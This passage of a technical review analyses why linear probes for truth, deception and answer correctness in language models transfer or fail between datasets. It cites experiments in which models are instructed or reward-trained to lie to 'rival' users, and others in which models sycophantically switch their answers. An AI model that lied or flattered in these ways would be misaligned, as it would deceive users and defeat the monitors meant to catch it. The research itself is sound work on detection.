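The mixed probe had two advantages over the ally-fitted one: labelled rival trials and more calibration examples (700 against roughly 350). Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers of examples. The result therefore shows that a linear probe can recover the truth on rival trials, but not how much of the improvement comes from separating the two labels. Jayabahu also did not keep the mixed probes' scores on held-out ally trials, so the results don't establish that one readout works for both roles. Jayabahu used steering to examine separately whether the model uses the direction. All of the main results come from one game with single-token answers.

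Jayabahu considers the most important limit to be that the prompt states the bit, so the mixed probe may be reading a copy of the input rather than anything the network worked out. In a second version of the game, the model has to infer the bit. For example, the prompt might say that queue P holds 74 items, that queue Q holds 21, and that the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. Here the bit is 0. On an instructed Gemma, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. A copied bit would have been readable much earlier, as the stated bit was at layer 4.

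This version does not reproduce the main result, though. In one of the two runs, the model lied on 54.5 per cent of rival trials and answered correctly on only 73.3 per cent of ally trials, and the ally-fitted probe's score never fell below 0.374. Three attempts to teach this version by reward failed.

### When two labels almost always agree

Aliasing can also be partial. A common way to build a deception probe is to tell a model to be honest in half of the calibration examples and deceptive in the other half, and to use the instruction as the label. The hope is that the probe will detect lies. Jayabahu works out how often "the instruction was deceptive" and "the answer is false" agree, for situations in which the deceptive instruction calls for a lie:

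agreement = ½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Here d_honest and d_deceptive are the rates of lying under the honest and deceptive instructions. Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8 per cent of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8 per cent under the deceptive one, so the labels agreed on 78.5 per cent of trials. Gemma and Qwen followed both instructions every time, so their labels agreed on all trials.

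A researcher can tell which label a probe follows only from trials where the labels disagree. If the labels agree 95 per cent of the time, a researcher needs about 500 trials to expect 25 disagreements, and if they agree 99 per cent of the time, about 2,500. Jayabahu used five wordings of the instructions, calibrating probes on four and using the fifth to test whether the probe's score tracked actual lying under the deceptive instruction. Two wordings gave enough disagreements. At the final layer, the AUROC was 0.607 for one and 0.080 for the other, so probes built in the same way ranked lies in opposite directions.

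### A fresh probe for every prompt

Researchers who compare prompts, models or stages of training often calibrate a new probe for each. Jayabahu tested this practice on an instructed Llama-3.1-8B, using a simpler game in which the model replies with the digit itself. Jayabahu kept the model's weights fixed and varied the instructions on how to treat rivals across 15 system prompts. Probes refitted on ally trials for each of 14 prompts had truth AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. A single probe, fitted on ally trials with the remaining prompt and then frozen, scored from 0.875 to 1.000 on rival trials with the same 14 prompts.

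With a prompt telling the model always to lie to rivals and never to reveal the value, the refitted probe scored 1.000 on rival trials. When the prompt added that this applied to every request without exception, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. Both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly under this second prompt. With about 350 calibration examples and 4,096 weights, many different readouts can be perfect on ally trials, and ally data alone are not enough to tell which will work on rival trials.

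A refitted score depends on the activations and on the probe, and both change from one prompt to the next. Write A(w, D) for the AUROC of probe w on data D, with r for the reference prompt and m for the most insistent one. Then

A(w_m, D_m) − A(w_r, D_r) = [A(w_m, D_m) − A(w_r, D_m)] + [A(w_r, D_m) − A(w_r, D_r)]

Only the probe changes in the first bracket, and only the activations change in the second. A probe fitted on the reference prompt scored 0.998 on that prompt, so the total drop of 0.918 splits into 0.906 from the change of probe and 0.012 from the change in activations. Someone who had only the two refitted scores could easily have attributed the whole drop to the model.

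At the final layer, the activations differed from those under the reference prompt by 24 per cent of their length on ally trials and 36 per cent on rival trials, averaged over the 14 prompts. The frozen probe's scores show only that these changes mostly preserved the ranking along one direction. Jayabahu did not test whether another reference prompt would have given the same result.

A frozen probe's score can also mislead. When Jayabahu took mixed probes calibrated on the stated bit and applied them to the inferred bit in a reward-trained Gemma, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282. Refitted probes reached 1.000 by layer 24. The frozen score alone would have suggested that the inferred bit was missing or reversed.

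### Exclusive-or directions

In the game, the prescribed answer is the exclusive-or of two features, the secret bit and whether the user is a rival. Computing it is useful for the game, but language models also seem to make exclusive-ors linearly decodable when they have no obvious use for them. An informal experiment on LLaMA-2-13B put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities and their negations. A linear probe at layer 14 could almost perfectly separate prompts with exactly one of two features, Alice as the speaker and "not" in the statement, from prompts with both or neither. The effect may not be general. In another model, a probe for the exclusive-or of the speaker and the sentiment of a product review reached at most 75 per cent accuracy, which a probe can achieve by computing "or".

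Such directions create aliasing that the researcher has no reason to expect. Suppose the label is a feature a, and another feature b never varies in the calibration data. If both are written as +1 or −1, their exclusive-or is the product ab, up to its sign. While b is constant, ab always equals a or always equals −a, so the probe also puts weight on the direction for ab. If b changes in the new data, that direction's relationship to the label reverses. The earlier formula applies, with s₁ as the strength of a and s₂ as the strength of ab, and equal strengths again reduce the AUROC to 0.5.

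A truth probe calibrated on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, probably because most exclusive-or directions are weak. Every dataset holds something constant, such as the language, topic or format, so if all exclusive-ors were as strong as the features they combine, linear probes would hardly ever transfer. If a feature has a strength of 2 and its exclusive-or with the constant feature is a third as strong, the AUROC falls only from 0.999 to 0.991 when the constant feature changes. In LLaMA-2-13B, the speaker and the word "not" lined up with two of the three directions along which the activations varied most, while their exclusive-or appeared only from the sixth direction onwards.

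A network can also make only a limited number of exclusive-ors available to linear probes. By a theorem of Forster's, a network needs at least 2^(n/2) − 1 activations for linear probes to separate every exclusive-or of n independent features. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 activations, which is enough for at most 24 features.

It is unsettled why the directions exist. They may be a by-product of interference, in which the network represents one feature slightly differently when another is present and a probe picks up the difference. Some are probably useful to the model. For example, a statement about which country a city is in is true when either the city and country match or the sentence is negated, but not both, which is the exclusive-or of those two features. There is no reason to expect a useful direction to be weak, which may be part of why Marks and Tegmark's probes transferred so poorly from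 plain statements to negated ones.

Jayabahu produced the failure deliberately in the version with the queues. The bit there is the exclusive-or of which number is larger and whether the rule says "more than" or "fewer than". If calibration uses only "more than" rules, the bit is the same label as "the first number is larger". At layer 16 of Gemma, the AUROCs were:

| Score | Calibration rules | Measurement rules | AUROC |
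|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | "More than" | "More than" | 1.000 |
| Transfer | "More than" | "Fewer than" | 0.000 |
| Refitted target | "Fewer than" | "Fewer than" | 1.000 |
| Pooled (from a separate set of trials) | Both | Both | 0.530 |

The refitted score does not establish that the bit is still there and only the readout is wrong. With the rule fixed at "fewer than", the bit is just the opposite of "the first number is larger", so the refitted probe can succeed by reading that comparison alone. The probe calibrated on both rules is close to chance, although linear probes could read both the rule and the comparison perfectly at that layer. The network had probably not combined them yet, as in the exclusive-or calculation in bits. A refitted probe can therefore be aliased too, and in this case only the pooled score reveals it. At layer 28, the probe calibrated on "more than" rules scored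 0.939 on "fewer than" rules, presumably because the network had computed the bit by then.

### Combinations the probe has never seen

A linear probe can fail on new data even if calibration finds a readout that tracks exactly the right feature. This can happen when a network encodes more concepts than it has activations, so that the directions for different concepts overlap (superposition). *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies this with simulated data.

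Their smallest case has three concepts, z₁, z₂ and z₃, with values between 0 and 1, and only two activations. At most two concepts are active at once, and the label is whether z₁ is above 0.5. One arrangement that fits their assumptions is

y₁ = 2z₁ − ½z₂ − ½z₃, y₂ = (√3/2)(z₂ − z₃)

In the calibration data, z₁ occurs with z₂, and z₂ occurs with z₃. The probe y₁ + y₂/√3 equals 2z₁ − z₃. Whenever z₁ is active in these data, z₃ is zero, so the probe's score is 2z₁, and a threshold of 1 classifies every example correctly. In the new data, z₁ occurs with z₃. Subtracting z₃ from the score makes the probe miss half of the positive examples, and its accuracy falls to 75 per cent.

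The new data still contain the information, because a refitted probe, y₁ − y₂/√3, is perfect on them. The three pairs of concepts also occupy separate regions of the plane, so a nonlinear method could identify the active pair from y₁ and y₂ and then solve for its two values. But no single linear readout is perfect on all three pairs. A compromise that uses y₁ alone, with a threshold of 0.75, gets 93.75 per cent right on each pair that includes z₁. Calibrating on both kinds of data can remove aliasing completely, as it did in Jayabahu's game, but here some of the loss would remain.

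The same problem could affect large models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that if a network had a million concepts and 100 were active at a time, a suitable nonlinear method could recover them from about 920 activations, whereas linear readouts would need about 20,000. These figures are rough because the scaling formulas behind them leave out constant factors. Many language models have about 4,000 activations at each position, which is between the two estimates.

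As a remedy, Barin-Pacela and colleagues propose sparse coding, which looks for the few concepts that best explain each input. Given a dictionary W, whose columns are the directions of the concepts, it finds the code h that minimises

½ ‖y − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction of the activations, and the second penalises the total size of the entries in h, which pushes most of them to zero. A logistic classifier then predicts the label from h. Because the method solves for h separately for each input, h does not depend on which concepts occurred together in the calibration data.

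In larger simulations, 10 concepts were active at a time. The concept that determined the label occurred only with concepts from one half of the list during calibration, and only with concepts from the other half in the test. With up to 500 concepts, linear probes were 83 per cent accurate on the new combinations, and sparse coding with a dictionary learned from the data was 92 per cent accurate. In another experiment, with 100 concepts, 47 activations and at least 1,000 training samples, linear probes were 68 per cent accurate and sparse coding was 88 per cent accurate. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues supplied the true dictionary instead, accuracy was about 97 per cent regardless of the number of concepts.

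Learning the dictionary is the bottleneck. With 5,000 concepts, the average cosine similarity between the learned directions and the true ones was only about 0.25, and sparse coding did worse than a linear probe. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary together with a fixed network for computing the codes, had no consistent advantage over linear probes at any size.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues have not shown that linear probes on real language models fail in this way. They tested sparse coding on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, where it was on average 0.17 percentage points more accurate than a linear probe. However, the test examples came from the same datasets as the calibration examples. They know of no public benchmark that holds out combinations of concepts in natural text.

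## What does successful transfer show?

A high transfer score shows that a probe's readout does not depend mainly on cues found only in the source data. If a truth probe calibrated on statements about cities learned only to recognise pairs of cities and countries, its AUROC on statements about chemical elements would be about 0.5, because those statements contain no such pairs. An AUROC of 0.95 on the statements about elements would rule out the possibility that the probe had learned only those pairs.

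A probe can transfer well above chance and still depend partly on source-specific cues. In the worked example with two activations, if x₂ carries the label in the source but is only noise in the target, the source readout, x₁ + x₂, is 76.0 per cent accurate on the target. A probe refitted on the target would use x₁ alone and reach 84.1 per cent. Including x₂ therefore lowers target accuracy by 8.1 points, which a researcher can see only by comparing the two probes.

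The chance level can also differ from the obvious value. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* tests probes calibrated on Wikipedia text on three question-answering tasks. Each probe, and a rival method based on the model's confidence, flags the 20 per cent of answers it scores worst. In seven of nine combinations of model and task, between 10.9 and 13.4 per cent of the wrong answers were flagged only by the probe. These figures don't by themselves show that the probe is useful, because flagging at random gave 13.0 per cent in a similar test on ordinary text.

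Transfer also tests only the cues that differ between the two datasets. If a cue correlates with the label in both, a probe can rely on it in both, even if the cue is unrelated to the property the researcher had in mind.

### Shared formats in the brain

Neuroscientists were running transfer tests on brain scans by 2008, and they usually take success as evidence that a brain region represents something in a shared, abstract format. *Multivariate cross-classification* (Kaplan, Man and Greening, 2015) illustrates the method with apples and bananas. People look at the fruit in a scanner, and a researcher calibrates a classifier to tell which fruit they are seeing from the pattern of activity in a brain region. The people then touch the fruit, and the researcher applies the same classifier to the new scans. If it still identifies the fruit, the region represents the fruit in a way that does not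 depend on whether people see or touch it.

Testing a classifier on a different kind of data from the kind it was calibrated on can reveal differences between regions that testing on the same kind cannot. In one of the 2008 studies, people either made or watched the three gestures of rock, paper, scissors. Classifiers could identify the gesture from activity in the anterior intraparietal sulcus in both cases, but a classifier calibrated on making gestures did not work on watching them, or vice versa. The region may contain separate, intermingled groups of neurons for doing and for seeing. Kaplan's group, however, found a region where a classifier calibrated on the sounds of six objects could identify the same objects in silent videos, and vice versa.

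Sometimes transfer works in only one direction. In another study, a classifier calibrated on imagined hand actions worked on performed ones, but one calibrated on performed actions did not work on imagined ones. Kaplan and colleagues treat this as an unresolved problem. One possible cause is that performing an action adds strong signals, such as touch, and the classifier relies more on these than on the weaker signals that performed and imagined actions share.

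In *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) defined abstraction by successful transfer. They studied monkeys performing a task with several variables, where each combination of values is a condition. They held out whole conditions and tested the decoder on those, whereas a matched score holds out trials from every condition. They call the decoder's score on the held-out conditions cross-condition generalisation performance, and they define a variable as being in an abstract format if this score is high.

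A small model shows what the score measures. Take two variables, a and b, each either +1 or −1, and let the average activity in each of the four conditions be

x = a u + b v + c ab w

Here u, v and w are perpendicular directions of length 1, and c is the strength of the response to particular combinations. A decoder for a that is calibrated only on conditions with b = +1 learns the direction u + c w. Its output is a(1 + c²) in those conditions and a(1 − c²) in the new ones, where b = −1. If c is 0, the decoder works equally well in both. If c is ½, its output shrinks from 1.25a to 0.75a, so it still transfers. If c is 1, its output in the new conditions is 0. A decoder calibrated on all four conditions would use u and succeed for all these values of c, so ordinary held-out accuracy would not distinguish them.

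A nonzero c also has the benefit of letting a linear decoder read the exclusive-or of a and b from w. Bernardi and colleagues found a similar compromise in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex and hippocampus, and in simulated networks. Several variables were represented in an abstract format at the same time, and a linear classifier could still decode many others.

The format can develop with experience. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* compares how neurons distinguish two contexts when different pairs of colours signal them. Early in learning, the neurons' context preferences under the two pairs were not positively correlated (r = −0.15). By the end, the correlation was 0.37, and a decoder calibrated on one pair worked on the other.

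Soto and Narasiwodeyar (2023), in *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests*, argue that researchers read too much into successful transfer. Above-chance transfer is grounds to reject the hypothesis that the codes in the two contexts have nothing in common, but the codes could still overlap only slightly or match perfectly, or anything in between. They recommend also testing whether the decoder does worse in the new context than in the old one. If transfer is above chance and performance doesn't drop significantly, the code is probably invariant or at least tolerant of the change, but a significant drop makes the result inconclusive.

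Brain scans have a further problem, because each measured point, or voxel, pools the activity of many neurons. Two separate groups of neurons could encode the same property in two contexts and still produce the same total in every voxel. A classifier would then transfer perfectly between codes that share no neurons. Soto and Narasiwodeyar tested cross-classification in the primary visual cortex, where earlier research had established that the code for a striped image's position changes with the orientation of the stripes. Cross-classification nevertheless gave strong evidence that the code for position was tolerant of changes in orientation. Researchers can read an artificial network's activations directly, so pooling should distort their results mainly when they average over tokens or image patches before probing, but the argument about partial overlap applies to any probe.

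### Correctness or the model's own judgement?

A probe can also transfer because it tracks a different property that usually agrees with the label in every dataset tested. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, examines probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. Models tend to endorse their correct answers and reject their wrong ones, so a probe calibrated on correctness may track the model's judgement instead (a partial form of aliasing). If a model judges 80 per cent of its answers correctly in every dataset, a probe that tracks only this judgement will be 80 per cent accurate on each, and will look like a correctness probe that transfers.

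Lu tested four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematical problems and on questions whose answer is an actor's name. Each model answered every question eight times. When a model gave both correct and wrong answers to a question, Lu picked one of each at random and asked the model, in a separate turn, whether it believed the answer was correct. The main analysis includes only confident judgements, where the model gave "yes" a probability of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3. The probes used the activations at the end of the answer, before the question about belief, so they had no access to the model's reply.

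Correct answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses help distinguish a probe for correctness from a probe for the model's judgement. A correctness probe should score the rejected correct answers higher, and a judgement probe should do the opposite. Lu first built an ordinary correctness probe by subtracting the average activations of wrong answers from those of correct answers, without using the judgements. Lu then tested the probe built on mathematics on films, and the one built on films on mathematics, in each of the four models. In all eight tests, the probe tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers higher, with an AUROC for correctness between 0.126 and 0.433 on these cases.

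To separate the two properties, Lu also computed a direction for each from the average activations of four groups, correct (C) or wrong (W) and endorsed (E) or rejected (R):

judgement = ½ [(μ_CE − μ_CR) + (μ_WE − μ_WR)]

correctness = ½ [(μ_CE − μ_WE) + (μ_CR − μ_WR)]

Each bracketed difference varies one property and holds the other fixed. The two directions add up to μ_CE − μ_WR, the difference between endorsed correct answers and rejected wrong ones, so a probe calibrated only on cases where judgement and correctness agree would mix the two directions. If they act independently, the stronger one determines how the mixed probe ranks the conflicting cases, as in Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals.

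The table gives the AUROCs on conflicting cases after transfer, averaged over the middle and later layers.

| Model | Transfer | Judgement direction, scored on judgement | Correctness direction, scored on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths to films | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films to maths | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths to films | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films to maths | 0.572 | 0.434 |
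| Qwen2.5-14B | Maths to films | 0.708 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films to maths | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Maths to films | 0.928 | 0.167 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Films to maths | 0.776 | 0.441 |

In every transfer, the judgement direction beat chance and the correctness direction did not. Lu found the same pattern when transferring both directions to two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and TruthfulQA, where the AUROCs were 0.544 to 0.823 for judgement and 0.206 to 0.487 for correctness. In the transfers between mathematics and films, the difference remained after adjusting for answer length and the probability that the model gave the answers.

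The correctness direction beat chance in only one of eight cases (Llama on mathematics) even on held-out questions from the domain it was calibrated on, so a change of dataset does not explain its failure. A likely reason is that the model misjudges these answers with high confidence, and so may contain no information about their correctness for a probe to extract. In Jayabahu's game, by contrast, the prompt contained the truth, and a probe calibrated on both roles could recover it.

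A lack of information would explain an AUROC of 0.5 but not one of 0.2. The lower scores may occur because the endorsed and rejected groups are too coarse. If the model endorses correct answers more strongly than wrong ones, then comparing correct with wrong answers inside the endorsed group also compares stronger with weaker endorsement, so the supposed correctness direction would partly be a judgement direction.

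These results do not show how often correctness probes fail in ordinary use, because Lu selected confident judgements on questions that the model answered inconsistently. They also cover only directions built from averages, and a probe fitted in another way might do better. It is also unclear what "judgement" means inside the model. Lu notes that it could reflect a commitment to the answer as well as an attempt to check it.

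### Six perfect scores and one template

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) reports what looks like ideal transfer for a deception probe. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave an honest answer and a lie for each of 36 facts, 12 each in geography, science and history. Nyoma calibrated a logistic regression on each subject in turn and tested it on each of the other two, using activations from about 70 per cent of the way through the network. The AUROC was 1.000 in all six tests.

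However, every lie came from a prompt that proposed a fiction game, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question. A program that searched the prompts for the word "fiction" would also have scored 1.000 on all six tests, so the probe could not have scored above the wording-only floor. Changing the subject from geography to history removes any cues about capitals but keeps the template. The AUROC was at least 0.965 at every layer, as one would expect if the probe were detecting something as simple as the prompt's format.

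Nyoma gives the same warning in the abstract and next to the results, and proposes a stricter test, in which the probe is calibrated on the fiction game and tested on a bluffing game. There, the model has to mislead a user and invents its own lie. Another experiment in the paper comes closer to this by changing both the model family and how lies are elicited. The average AUROC was 0.821, which is better evidence than the six perfect scores because the template changed too. Still, both games ask the model for something false, and a probe could detect the request instead of the lie.

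### Scoring only where two answers differ

The Alice and Bob prompts from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* make transfer more informative by separating two explanations for it. In the 2023 study, fine-tuning eight language models separately on each of 12 datasets produced 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer as the character named in the prompt would. Bob follows a mistaken rule, such as accepting a sum in the addition dataset if its first digit is one too high. The prompts differ only in the character's name, so a probe cannot rely on a difference in format.

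The study calibrated probes on Alice's prompts, where the model's output matches the truth. The main comparison then tested them on Bob's prompts, using only those where the two characters disagree, so the AUROC shows whether a probe tracks the truth or the model's output.

With a suitable choice of layer, the probes mostly followed the truth. The study measures this as the share they closed of the gap between two reference scores, one from a probe given Bob's labels on Bob's prompts and one from a probe given the correct labels on Alice's prompts. The best method closed 89 per cent of the gap. It was a logistic regression on two sets of activations for each question, one with the true answer appended and one with the false answer.

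In a harder test, the probes were trained on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, including questions on which Alice and Bob agree. The best method had an AUROC of 0.79, which closed 75 per cent of the gap between the reference scores of 0.53 and 0.87. Very little of the shortfall seems to come from missing information, since probes fitted to the correct labels on the final layer reached 0.862 on Bob's hard questions and 0.867 on Alice's.

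Supervised probes with similarly high matched scores could transfer very differently depending on the layer. Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, while some on later layers tracked the model's output instead. The study chose the layer without using any of Bob's prompts. It took the earliest layer whose matched AUROC had a margin over 0.5 of at least 95 per cent of the best layer's margin.

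The study also varied the wording of the prompts, using at least ten templates per dataset. The share recovered from Mistral 7B in the harder test then fell from 87 to 83 per cent for the best method and rose from 63 to 70 per cent for ordinary logistic regression. The share for Contrast Consistent Search, a method for finding truth without labels, fell from 67 per cent to about zero. The supervised probes' success thus does not seem to depend on a single template.

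The design rules out the model's output as the explanation for successful transfer. Probes calibrated on Bob's labels did not follow the model's output on Alice's prompts either, which suggests that the models represent both characters' answers whichever character the prompt names. A successful probe might therefore track what Alice would say rather than the truth, and these datasets cannot distinguish the two because Alice is always right.

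### When a transferred probe beats a fresh one

A probe's transfer score can exceed its matched score on the source data because the label is easier to predict in the target data. The probes in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* predict where a model does worse than its confidence suggests. In GPT-2, a probe calibrated on Wikipedia text scored 0.288 on Wikipedia and 0.539 on Python code, where closing brackets and indentation may make the signal clearer.

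It is more surprising when a transferred probe beats one refitted on the target, as happened with Qwen 2.5 3B. These are the study's results for all seven models on general web text:

| Model | Matched, Wikipedia | Transfer to web text | Refitted on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.263 | 0.190 | −0.021 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.255 | 0.191 | −0.029 |
| Llama 1B | 0.286 | 0.159 | −0.046 |
| Llama 3B | 0.091 | 0.041 | −0.033 |
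| Mistral 7B | 0.313 | 0.155 | −0.010 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.300 | 0.192 | 0.223 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.216 | 0.151 | 0.047 |

The study's tentative explanation is noisy labels. A token's label is 1 if the model's loss on it is higher than a regression predicts from the model's confidence and the size of the activations. Web text is more varied than Wikipedia, so the regression fits less well and more of the labels reflect chance features of the text. It is unclear why Phi-3 Mini is an exception.

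A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that a label shifts the activations by a distance m in one direction or its opposite, and that each of the d activations also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A probe built from the difference between the class averages of N examples, a share ε of which have the wrong label at random, has an accuracy of about

Φ( m / √(1 + d / (N m² (1 − 2ε)²)) )

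Noise and scarcity have the same effect here, because N and ε appear only in the product N(1 − 2ε)². If 30 per cent of the labels are wrong, 4,000 examples are worth only 640 correctly labelled ones. With 4,000 activations and m = 1, no probe can be more than 84.1 per cent accurate, and the formula gives:

| Calibration examples | Wrong labels | Accuracy on correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | None | 83.0% |
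| 40,000 | 30% | 78.4% |
| 4,000 | None | 76.0% |
| 4,000 | 30% | 64.5% |

Suppose the source data are the 40,000 clean examples, the target data are the 4,000 noisy ones, and the label has the same direction in both. On the target, the transferred probe is then 83.0 per cent accurate and the refitted probe 64.5 per cent. If 30 per cent of the test labels are also wrong, the measured accuracies are 63.2 and 55.8 per cent, so the transferred probe still scores higher.

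A matched score can be too low because the probe had too little data, even when repeated fits agree closely. Probes on Qwen 2.5 0.5B scored between 0.145 and 0.153 on Wikipedia text when they had 150 to 450 tokens per activation. The score rose to 0.215 with 600 tokens and 0.248 with 1,000. At 150 tokens, the standard deviation between repeated fits was only 0.005, so the low score could have been mistaken for a precise measurement of a weak signal.

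This also affects how we divide a transfer loss into parts. For Qwen 2.5 3B, the matched score on Wikipedia is 0.284 higher than the refitted score on web text, and this drop would normally count as information missing from the target. But the transferred probe extracts a signal of 0.190 from the same web text activations, so at most 0.073 of the matched score can be missing.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar reversal with truth probes on Llama-3.1-8B. They calibrated some probes on simple factual statements about six topics, such as cities and animals, and others on MMLU questions paired with a correct or an incorrect answer. When tested on MMLU, the probes calibrated on factual statements generally had the higher AUROC.

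Bao and colleagues do not explain the result, but their set-up suggests several possible causes. They drew 50 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and used two answers per question, so a random 70 per cent gives 3,990 calibration examples. That is fewer than the model's 4,096 activations at each position, so a linear probe can easily overfit. MMLU also includes expert questions that the model may be unable to answer. If the probe is meant to detect what the model represents as true, the labels on those questions are partly noise, whereas the model probably represents most of the simple facts correctly.

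The random split may have lowered the MMLU probes' scores as well, if it put one answer to a question in the training set and the other in the test set, as can happen with statements and their negations. The researchers also chose the layer that best separated true from false factual statements, which may not be the best one for MMLU.

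## How well do truth and deception probes transfer between datasets?

Probes for truth and deception often reach an AUROC above 0.9 on held-out examples of the data they were calibrated on. The same probes can score from about 0.1 to nearly 1 on another dataset, depending on the pair of datasets.

### Reading a transfer table

The transfer table below uses the worked example with two activations. Its rows are calibration datasets, its columns are measurement datasets, and its cells give accuracy in per cent. In all three datasets, x₁ is the label plus noise. The other activation, x₂, carries the label in dataset A, the label with its sign flipped in dataset B, and only noise in dataset C.

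| Calibrated on | Measured on A | Measured on B | Measured on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92.1 | 50.0 | 76.0 |
| B | 50.0 | 92.1 | 76.0 |
| C | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |

On dataset C, probe A scores 76.0 and the refitted probe scores 84.1, so probe A loses 8.1 points by using the wrong readout. Probe A's drop along the row, from 92.1 to 76.0, is about twice as large because C also has less information to extract.

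Probe C has the lowest matched score of the three but the highest average transfer score, 84.1 per cent compared with 63.0 for each of the others. Only its row in the table shows that a single readout can reach 84.1 per cent on both A and B. A researcher would need a pooled probe to find that out.

### One truth direction or several?

The 2024 forum report *How well do truth probes generalise?* compared probing methods on Llama-2-13b-chat, and 36 per cent of them recovered more than 80 per cent of the in-dataset accuracy on other datasets. This threshold is lower than it sounds. If in-dataset accuracy is 90 per cent, the threshold is 72 per cent accuracy, and guessing on balanced data already recovers 56 per cent of the in-dataset accuracy.

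Results like this are compatible with two opposed positions, which Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues later tried to reconcile in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026). The first is that language models have a general truth direction, which probes miss when their calibration data are too narrow. According to Ying and colleagues, Liu, Chen and others found in 2024 that probes fitted on a single dataset lost about 25 per cent of their accuracy on other datasets, whereas probes fitted on more than 40 datasets generalised robustly. In the same year, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained the failures on negated statements with two directions. One carries truth with the same sign in plain and negated statements, like x₁ in datasets A and B, and the other reverses sign, like x₂.

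Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) take the opposite position in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They asked Qwen 2.5 7B questions from seven datasets, had another language model mark the answers, and calibrated a probe on each dataset to predict whether an answer was correct. Probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA. Probes for biology and mathematics mostly did not transfer to other subjects, and probes for other subjects mostly did not transfer to them. Results were similar for two other models.

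They also compared the probes' weight vectors. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and across the table, cosine similarity had a correlation of 0.59 with transfer. When they used a penalty that sets most weights to zero, the probes for different tasks kept nonzero weights on almost entirely different activations.

This geometric evidence is weaker than the transfer scores. Two probes with a cosine just below 0.5 are far from orthogonal. With 3,584 activations, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.02, so even probes with a cosine of 0.3 are much more similar than random directions. Sparse probes can also differ without using different information, because if two activations carry nearly the same signal, the penalty may keep one on the first dataset and the other on the second. Azizian and colleagues suggest that transfer fails because activations from different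 tasks form separate clusters, but distance between clusters alone cannot lower a linear probe's AUROC, since adding the same vector to every activation vector in a dataset does not change how the probe ranks the examples.

The two camps also tend to use different labels. Azizian and colleagues predict whether the model's own answer is correct, while most claims of a general direction concern statements that somebody else wrote to be true or false. Lu's results on self-judgement suggest that a model may have no internal sign that its confident mistakes are mistakes. In that case, a correctness probe has to rely on features that correlate with errors in each dataset, such as an unfamiliar name or a long calculation, and it could fail to transfer even if the model had a perfectly general truth direction for statements of facts it has learned.

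### The truthfulness spectrum

Ying and colleagues propose that directions of different generality coexist, ranging from those that work on every kind of truth to those that work on only one. To test this, they assembled true and false statements of five types: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. For example, "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counts as fictionally true. They adapted the ethical statements from an existing dataset and had another language model write the rest.

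They added two unusual kinds of lie. In the sycophantic set, a model first answers a science question without the user's opinion, then switches to a different answer after a user who claims a degree in the subject endorses that answer. The honest controls are cases where the model keeps its original answer. In the expectation-inverted set, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement violates the instruction and counts as the lie.

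On Llama-3.3-70B, every matched AUROC was above 0.95, and probes calibrated on any of the five truth types worked well on the other four. These transfer scores may be slightly inflated, since Ying and colleagues chose the layer and probe type based on performance across the same five types. On the sycophantic and expectation-inverted sets, the probes' average AUROC was only about 0.55.

Every true statement in the expectation-inverted set is labelled a lie, so a truth probe that tracked literal truth would have an AUROC close to 0 there, while one that tracked obedience to the prompt would have an AUROC close to 1. A value near 0.5 fits neither explanation. Probes calibrated on the expectation-inverted set and tested on the five truth types scored about 0.28, as one might expect if they partly tracked literal truth with the sign reversed.

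A probe calibrated on all the datasets together did about as well on each dataset as the best single-dataset probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that calibration on one dataset fails to find it. Azizian and colleagues had interpreted a similar result differently. Their probe for all seven tasks did only slightly worse than the seven specialised probes, and so did a plain sum of the seven weight vectors. They took this as evidence that the directions were separate, because overlapping directions would have interfered with one another in the sum.

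A simple calculation shows why a pooled score cannot settle the matter. Suppose that seven tasks each have their own direction, all perpendicular, and that on each task the label has a strength of 3 along that task's direction, with noise of standard deviation 1. Along the other six directions, the activations vary with a standard deviation of only 0.2. A specialised probe has an accuracy of Φ(3) = 99.9 per cent. The sum of all seven directions has an accuracy of

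Φ(3 / √(1 + 6 × 0.2²)) = 99.6 per cent

The pooled probe is therefore almost perfect on all seven tasks, although the tasks share nothing and a probe trained on any one of them performs at chance on the others. It meets Ying and colleagues' definition, which requires only a single direction that works on all the tasks, but it would be useless on an eighth task.

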